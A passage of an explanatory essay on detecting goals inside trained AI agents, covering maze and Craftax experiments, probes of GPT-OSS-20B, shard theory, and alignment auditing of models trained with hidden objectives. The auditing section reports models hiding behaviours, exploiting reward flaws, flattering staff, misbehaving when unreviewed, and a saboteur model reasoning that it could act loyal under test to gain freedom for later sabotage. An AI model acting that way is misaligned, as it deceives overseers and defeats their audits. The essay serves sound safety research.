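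The last objection is that looking inside a system may not reveal its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, since different networks can do the same thing in different ways, though they accept that the probes may be at fault. The test was also unusually demanding, because the probes had to find one code shared by separately trained networks. Bush and colleagues read a Sokoban network's plans from that network's own activity, which is closer to what a safety researcher would do.

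Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching agents in realistic simulations instead, without assuming that they have goals, though they accept that goal measures can be useful tools. Their main point is sound as it applies to behaviour. MacDermott's score measures how well a description fits behaviour, which is all Dennett would require. But if a goal is an internal representation that steers behaviour, a good fit is only a reason to look for that representation.

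### Predicting what an agent will do next

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an agent's past behaviour can reveal about what it will do in a new environment. They assume that a model of the world guides the agent, and derive mathematical bounds on what it might do, which no method that uses behaviour alone can narrow. Arghal and colleagues explain that the difficulty comes from differences between the agent's model and the real environment, and from changes in the environment.

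Suppose a mouse in a grid always walks round a patch of dark squares. It may find them unpleasant, or it may believe that they are holes. An observer can't tell which from this behaviour, but the difference could matter in a new grid where the mouse can reach cheese only by crossing dark squares. A mouse that finds them unpleasant may cross anyway, while one that believes they are holes will stay put.

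The bounds are also useful, because a researcher who knows the range of possible behaviour can check whether all of it is safe. They apply only to behavioural data, and Arghal and colleagues argue for adding evidence from inside the agent, so that researchers can compare its actions with its beliefs about its surroundings.

Under inverse planning, if a trained agent plans for a goal, the goal that best explains its behaviour in some grids should also predict its behaviour in others, including grids where its usual route no longer works. MacDermott's two-square example can show how a proposed goal could fail this test. Suppose the cheese is always on the right during training and the mouse always goes right. "It wants cheese" and "it wants to be on the right" both score 0.69. If the researcher then puts the cheese on the left half the time and the mouse keeps going right, the score for cheese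 drops to 0, while the score for the right-hand square stays at 0.69. The mouse may still have only a habit of turning right, so the researcher would next have to start it where the right-hand square lies in another direction.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested part of this prediction by running their algorithm on simulated reinforcement learning agents whose goals they knew. It picked the right goal 58% of the time in the gem mazes and 82% in the word task. They did not check whether the inferred goals still predicted the agents' behaviour after the environment changed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such tests could separate true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour, but leave them for future work.

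## Looking for a goal inside a trained agent

Moving the cheese shows whether a mouse wants the cheese or the top right corner. With a more capable system, researchers might not think of the right test, so some have looked for goals inside trained agents instead.

An agent shows *goal misgeneralisation* when it stays competent in a new situation but uses that competence to pursue something its designers did not intend. A delivery robot that crosses ice safely but delivers to the wrong house has misgeneralised its goal, whereas one that falls over on the ice has lost an ability. In a clear example, Langosco and colleagues trained networks to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. For one of these networks, they always put the cheese among the 25 squares nearest the top right corner. When they later put it elsewhere, the network sometimes ignored it and made its way skilfully towards the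 corner.

### The maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of that network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network has 3.5 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and takes a small picture of each maze as input. The team first asked when the agent goes for the cheese. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, and when it was far from the square where the routes split, whether measured in steps or in a straight line.

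The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because the behavior of an agent that plans a route to the cheese should depend on how many steps away the cheese is. Mini and colleagues conclude that the sight of nearby cheese activates the pursuit of it, but the evidence is thin. Without the straight-line distance, the model's predictions were still right 81.7% of the time. In 12 other networks, trained with the cheese in larger or smaller areas, the effect disappeared in three and reversed in one.

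The team then looked about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid over the maze. They picked out 11 channels by eye because the activity in them peaked where the cheese was. To test these channels, the team replaced the activity in them with activity from another maze, which is a form of activation patching. Across 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely action where the routes split 40% of the time if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and 11% of the time if it was in the same place. The 11% is a control, which should be close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position.

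In a second control, the team patched 11 other channels chosen at random, and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed on average over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Other maze has its cheese in the same place | Other maze chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the cheese was likely to be elsewhere. All the changes were small, probably because from most squares the agent goes the same way wherever the cheese is. The cheese-tracking channels also disturbed the agent more than random ones when the cheese had not moved. They may carry other information or, as Mini and colleagues suspect, they may just have more influence on what the agent does.

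Finally, the team tried to send the agent to squares they chose. In one channel, they set a single number, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to a high value at the position matching the target square. The agent often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. They then removed the cheese and measured the agent's probability of taking each step of the direct path to the target. On 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.65 per step when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all 11. Because these are probabilities per step, even at 0.70 an agent would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 3% of the time. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track it. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner.

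### Where the cheese is and what the agent wants

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal. A more cautious description is that they represent where the cheese is. An agent that still sought cheese, but had a false belief about the cheese's position, would also walk to the edited square.

Another of the team's experiments supports this reading. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese, subtracted its activity in the same maze without cheese, and called the difference the *cheese vector*. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activity as the agent moved through the maze, the agent usually behaved as if the cheese were not there. The same vector worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. A vector that encoded the goal of reaching cheese should work wherever the cheese is. Adding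 the vector also did not make the agent pursue cheese more strongly.

The corner is a better place to look for a goal because it contains nothing for the agent to see. The team made a *top-right vector* by comparing the network's activity in a maze with its activity in a version where a path reached further into the corner. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. The team suggests that the network tracks how much priority the corner deserves. Such a priority would be much closer to a goal than a position is. But because the vector came from a change to the maze, it might only encode that there is an open path into the corner.

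If researchers could make the agent seek something else while its representation of the maze stayed correct, that would settle the question. But training rewarded this network only for getting cheese, so it may have no other target to switch to.

### What the input already gives away

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find a goal inside an agent with more things to pursue. The agent plays Craftax, a game inspired by Minecraft where it must survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. It earns a reward the first time it completes each achievement. The agent is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with about 5 million weights, and it was trained for a billion steps. If it works towards one achievement at a time, its activations might contain a record of the current one.

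Probes predicted with high accuracy what the agent was about to pursue, but probes that received only the raw observation (what the agent could see and what it was carrying) did just as well. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the probes had found a goal. The situation often makes the next move obvious. If an agent is hungry and stands next to a cow, an onlooker or a probe can predict that it will attack the cow, whether or not anything in the agent represents eating.

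Studies that probe a network for goals need a baseline trained on the raw input. A network's activations contain a lot of information about its input, so a probe can succeed by detecting a cow in the input rather than the agent's plan to eat it. Probes trained on the Sokoban network's activations beat this baseline, predicting future moves far better than probes trained on the board.

The Craftax agent failed the test, and the post concludes that it does not appear to represent explicit goals. The baseline alone cannot show that. If an agent always chose its goal based on its surroundings, a good enough probe could predict the goal from those surroundings, even if the agent also represented the goal and acted on it. Researchers have to intervene to rule this out. The post reports an attempt to push the agent towards other goals using the directions the probes had learned, which also failed.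 Together, the two failures make a reasonable case against goals encoded in this simple way, but not against goals encoded in a more complicated way.

Editing the agent's weights worked much better. The researchers made copies of the agent and trained each for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalising changes to the weights. They then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to make it score as well as the retrained copy. Depending on the transplant, the agent hunted cows, made torches or built bridges across water.

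The transplants may have strengthened drives that the agent already had, or they may have taught it something new. We can't tell which from the small number of weights, because the penalty encouraged training to find small changes. All the new rewards were also for things that had been useful to the agent in the normal game. A comparison with a useless activity, such as walking in circles, would help. If that took just as few weights, the small number would not be evidence of what the agent wanted before. The post describes its results on this question as inconclusive.

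### A language model with a blurred map

Arghal and colleagues knew their agent's goal because they gave it to the agent in words. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with about 20 billion weights that anyone can download, to reach a marked square on a grid in as few steps as possible. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and written out as text. The researchers wanted to know whether the model's actions made sense given its internal picture of the grid.

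To reconstruct that picture, they recorded the model's activity just before it began to reason, and trained a probe to predict from that activity what was on each square. A linear probe was right only 39% of the time on grids 11 squares wide, while a small neural network probe was right 76% of the time. The resulting map usually marked several squares around the true goal and missed many walls, though its best guess for the goal was on average less than two squares off. A baseline that used the raw input would be pointless, since the prompt already contains a perfect map. The results show that the model carries a rough copy of the map forward to this point.

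The researchers then compared each of the model's moves with the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded map:

| Width of grid | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes on the real grid that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
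| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model's actions broadly fit its internal map, and that many of its mistakes come from errors in that map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But the figures support this only weakly. The real grid accounted for the model's moves better than the decoded map did at every grid size, which we wouldn't expect if the model were acting on the decoded map. And since one or two of the four possible moves are usually best, even random mistakes would often be right on the decoded map.

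The researchers attributed the shortfall to treating a blurred goal as a single square. When they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps did account for more moves than the real grid. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct, so some improvement was inevitable.

Reasoning also changed what a probe could decode. The probe's accuracy on the map fell from about 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards, while its accuracy on the model's next move rose from 42% to 66%. A researcher who probed the model only after it reasoned would find its next move more easily than its destination.

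This is the agent that went after a useless key. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs when the useless key was on one of its two routes, and in 75.5% of runs on the same grids without a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that what the agent learned about keys in training competes with the goal in the prompt.

Their patching experiments are the best evidence that a model may not use a map that researchers can read from its activity. They moved either the agent or the goal on small grids so that the best move changed, and kept only cases where the model moved correctly on both versions. Then they copied activity from one version into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the point and in the layer where the map was easiest to read. Patching worked only when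 they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. As a control, they patched between grids with the same best move, and the model's move stayed the same in all 144 attempts.

The researchers infer that the relevant information is spread over many layers. That may well be right, but we learn little else from the successful patches. Replacing the activity for the grid's text in every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. Replacing the activity just before the answer may only copy a decision the model has already made. In both cases the model still goes to the marked square, so the patches changed the goal's location but not the goal of reaching it.

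### One search process or many drives

Researchers who find an agent's goal would like to change it. Wentworth's retargeting plan, from *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, works only if the agent has a general-purpose search process whose target can be replaced. In that case, engineers could make sure the system pursues the target they chose. They would still have to choose a safe target, and Wentworth concedes that a slightly wrong one would be disastrous in a superintelligent system. They would probably also have to write the target in the network's internal terms, and retarget the search process repeatedly during training while it was still forming.

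Wentworth's best evidence that such a process can exist comes from people. In the comments on the post, Wentworth lists tasks that one colleague had handled in the previous couple of years, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealing with neighbours who complained about a party, and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Nobody has a ready-made reflex for each of these, so people must be able to direct their planning at new goals. This fits the experiments in which people began within seconds to work for a meaningless picture. Wentworth adds that people mostly act on stored answers instead of using this ability.

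One critic in the comments replied that search takes too much computation to account for most of a system's intelligence. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, and then most of its intelligence lies in how it came up with them. Giving it a new rule for choosing among the ten would achieve little if they all served the old goal.

The rival view is that agents have many drives, each triggered by certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the AI safety research centre CHAI, summarises a theory of this kind by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who call the drives *shards*. Suppose a friend smiles at someone, and this feels rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend or to tell a joke, and makes them more likely to recur in similar situations. After many such events,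 the person has a friendship shard. According to LessWrong's page on *shard theory*, the same should happen in a neural network, where reward strengthens the circuits that produced the rewarded behaviour. Complex shards might bargain with one another, which could explain why people act against their better judgement. Hommel's competing selection criteria are a similar idea from psychology.

If shard theory is right, engineers would have to find the individual drives and strengthen or weaken them, because there is no single place to insert a new target. The maze network goes for the cheese when the cheese is near and otherwise for the corner. This seems to fit the theory, though Turner supervised the study and so is not a neutral party. The same behaviour also fits a single goal in which cheese is worth less the further away it is. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have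 to show that they can change one drive without affecting the other.

The Craftax transplants come closer to showing this. The post found separate sets of weights for separate goals, and no common set that researchers could redirect to any goal. It compares the agent's behaviour to a shard that activates under certain conditions. The attraction to the useless key, which the language model's instructions did not fully suppress, looks similar. The Sokoban network is counterevidence because it does search, but its target is built into the same weights that do the searching.

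Language models are a harder case for shard theory, because they accept new goals in every prompt. GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal because it was instructed to in a paragraph of text. A general search process would explain this, but so would a very large collection of learned skills that instructions can switch on. The difference may matter less for Wentworth's purposes than it seems, because, as the Craftax post points out, a model trained on vast amounts of text may already have learned goals about almost anything an engineer would want to target.

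### What would count as finding a goal

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* distinguishes two senses in which a system can be goal-directed. It is *behaviourally* goal-directed if attributing a goal to it helps predict what it does, and *mechanistically* goal-directed if its internals can be divided into a fairly compact goal and a process that pursues it. Two maze-solvers could behave alike even though one searches systematically and the other follows good rules of thumb. The mechanistic standard is demanding, and a representation of an outcome might steer an agent's behaviour even if the agent falls short of that standard.

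Whichever standard researchers choose, reading information out of a network is only a start. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recall that researchers in the late 2010s built up a long catalogue of things that probes could find in networks, and warn that it takes care to work out what follows from such findings. They also describe recent calls for claims about a network's insides to be falsifiable and reproducible. For goals, four questions could each produce an answer that counts against the claim:

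| Question | Maze network | Craftax agent | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the activity reveal more than the input does? | No, the picture shows the cheese | No | No, the prompt contains the map |
| Does editing change behaviour? | Yes, in part | Activations no, weights yes | Only across all layers |
| Is there a control for the edit? | Random channels, which mattered less | None with a useless activity as the reward | Grids with the same best move, which changed nothing |
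| Does the edit change what the agent seeks, and not just where it looks? | Perhaps, for the corner | Probably, but it may be new learning | No |

The last row is the hardest to satisfy. It would also help to test predictions in situations that were not used to find the goal. For example, if researchers believe they have switched an agent's goal from cheese to apples, spoiling the apples should now deter it, but spoiling the cheese should not.

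### Audits of models with a known secret

In all three studies, the researchers had to decide for themselves whether they had found a goal. In an *auditing game*, one team knows the answer because it trained an objective or habit into a language model and trained the model to hide it. Another team tries to identify that objective or habit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early game from 2025 in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was rewarded.

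People cannot play the same game again once they know the answer, so *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents instead. In one example, an agent looked inside the model, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to it. Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches* reports that a single investigation by these agents, which Anthropic developed, identified the root cause 10–13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

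Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or giving only praise to people who work at Anthropic. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It did this 16 times per model with each set of tools. Some of the results were:

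| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| A way to push the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

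The most successful tools did not look inside the model. Asking the model to write the user's side of a conversation worked well because it tended to reproduce its training examples. For instance, the model that flattered Anthropic's staff invented users who said they worked there, which gave the investigator the idea of checking how it treated Anthropic employees. Pushing models towards honesty backfired because they often confessed to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

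Tools that read the model's activity did help with some models. One tool breaks activity down into recognisable topics. In a model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, it picked out topics about governing AI, and the investigator's successes rose from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16. But two of the tools that used only text reached 15 in 16 on the same model.

Success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Some learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and the milder method, the easiest combination, and 22.2% on those trained with conversations and the stronger method, the hardest. On the hardest models, no tool improved on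 ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which combination is most like a goal that a model picks up by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes the same point about the whole approach of testing tools on deliberately trained models, and adds that it is unclear whether tools that find trained behaviours would find natural ones.

Newer tools describe a model's activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one such system in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. According to their LessWrong summary, investigators that used it were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than those that used the alternatives, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made it misaligned. The method in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors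 with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) needs that data. It compares the model's activity on the data with its activity on neutral text, then trains the model to describe the difference.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, instead measure how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They train it on blatant examples but let only a small share of the trainable weights change, then compare the result with ordinary training:

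recovered = score after training a few of the weights / score after training all of them

If the model already has the behaviour, changing a few weights should be enough to bring it out. This test resembles the Craftax transplants but adds a comparison they lacked, since the team also trained models on behaviours the models were not hiding. For example, an earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, the model recovered 0.64 of the first behaviour and none of the other two.

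The team also trained five small models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Training 5% of the weights distinguished all five from harmless models, which ten standard techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour had failed to do. The method also distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from the model they were made from, even though the training examples only resembled each model's hidden behaviour. The auditor still has to guess roughly what to look for, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

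These audits mostly look for behaviours, and a behaviour need not come from a goal. One of the AuditBench models becomes steadily more cheerful during a conversation, which could be purely a habit. The difference matters in a case described by Anthropic, which trained some models to be saboteurs and had auditors examine models without knowing which were the saboteurs. In one transcript, a model refused to release an AI system without authorisation, as a loyal model would. But in its written reasoning, it considered that this might be a test, and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later.

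That model's text revealed its goal, but other models' text may not. The AuditBench model that favours Russia would suit a stricter test, because its trainers know which country it favours. They could look for the activity that encodes this preference, replace Russia with another country in it, and ask the model for advice on the same policies. If they had found a goal, the advice should now favour the other country, while the model's factual answers about both countries stay the same.
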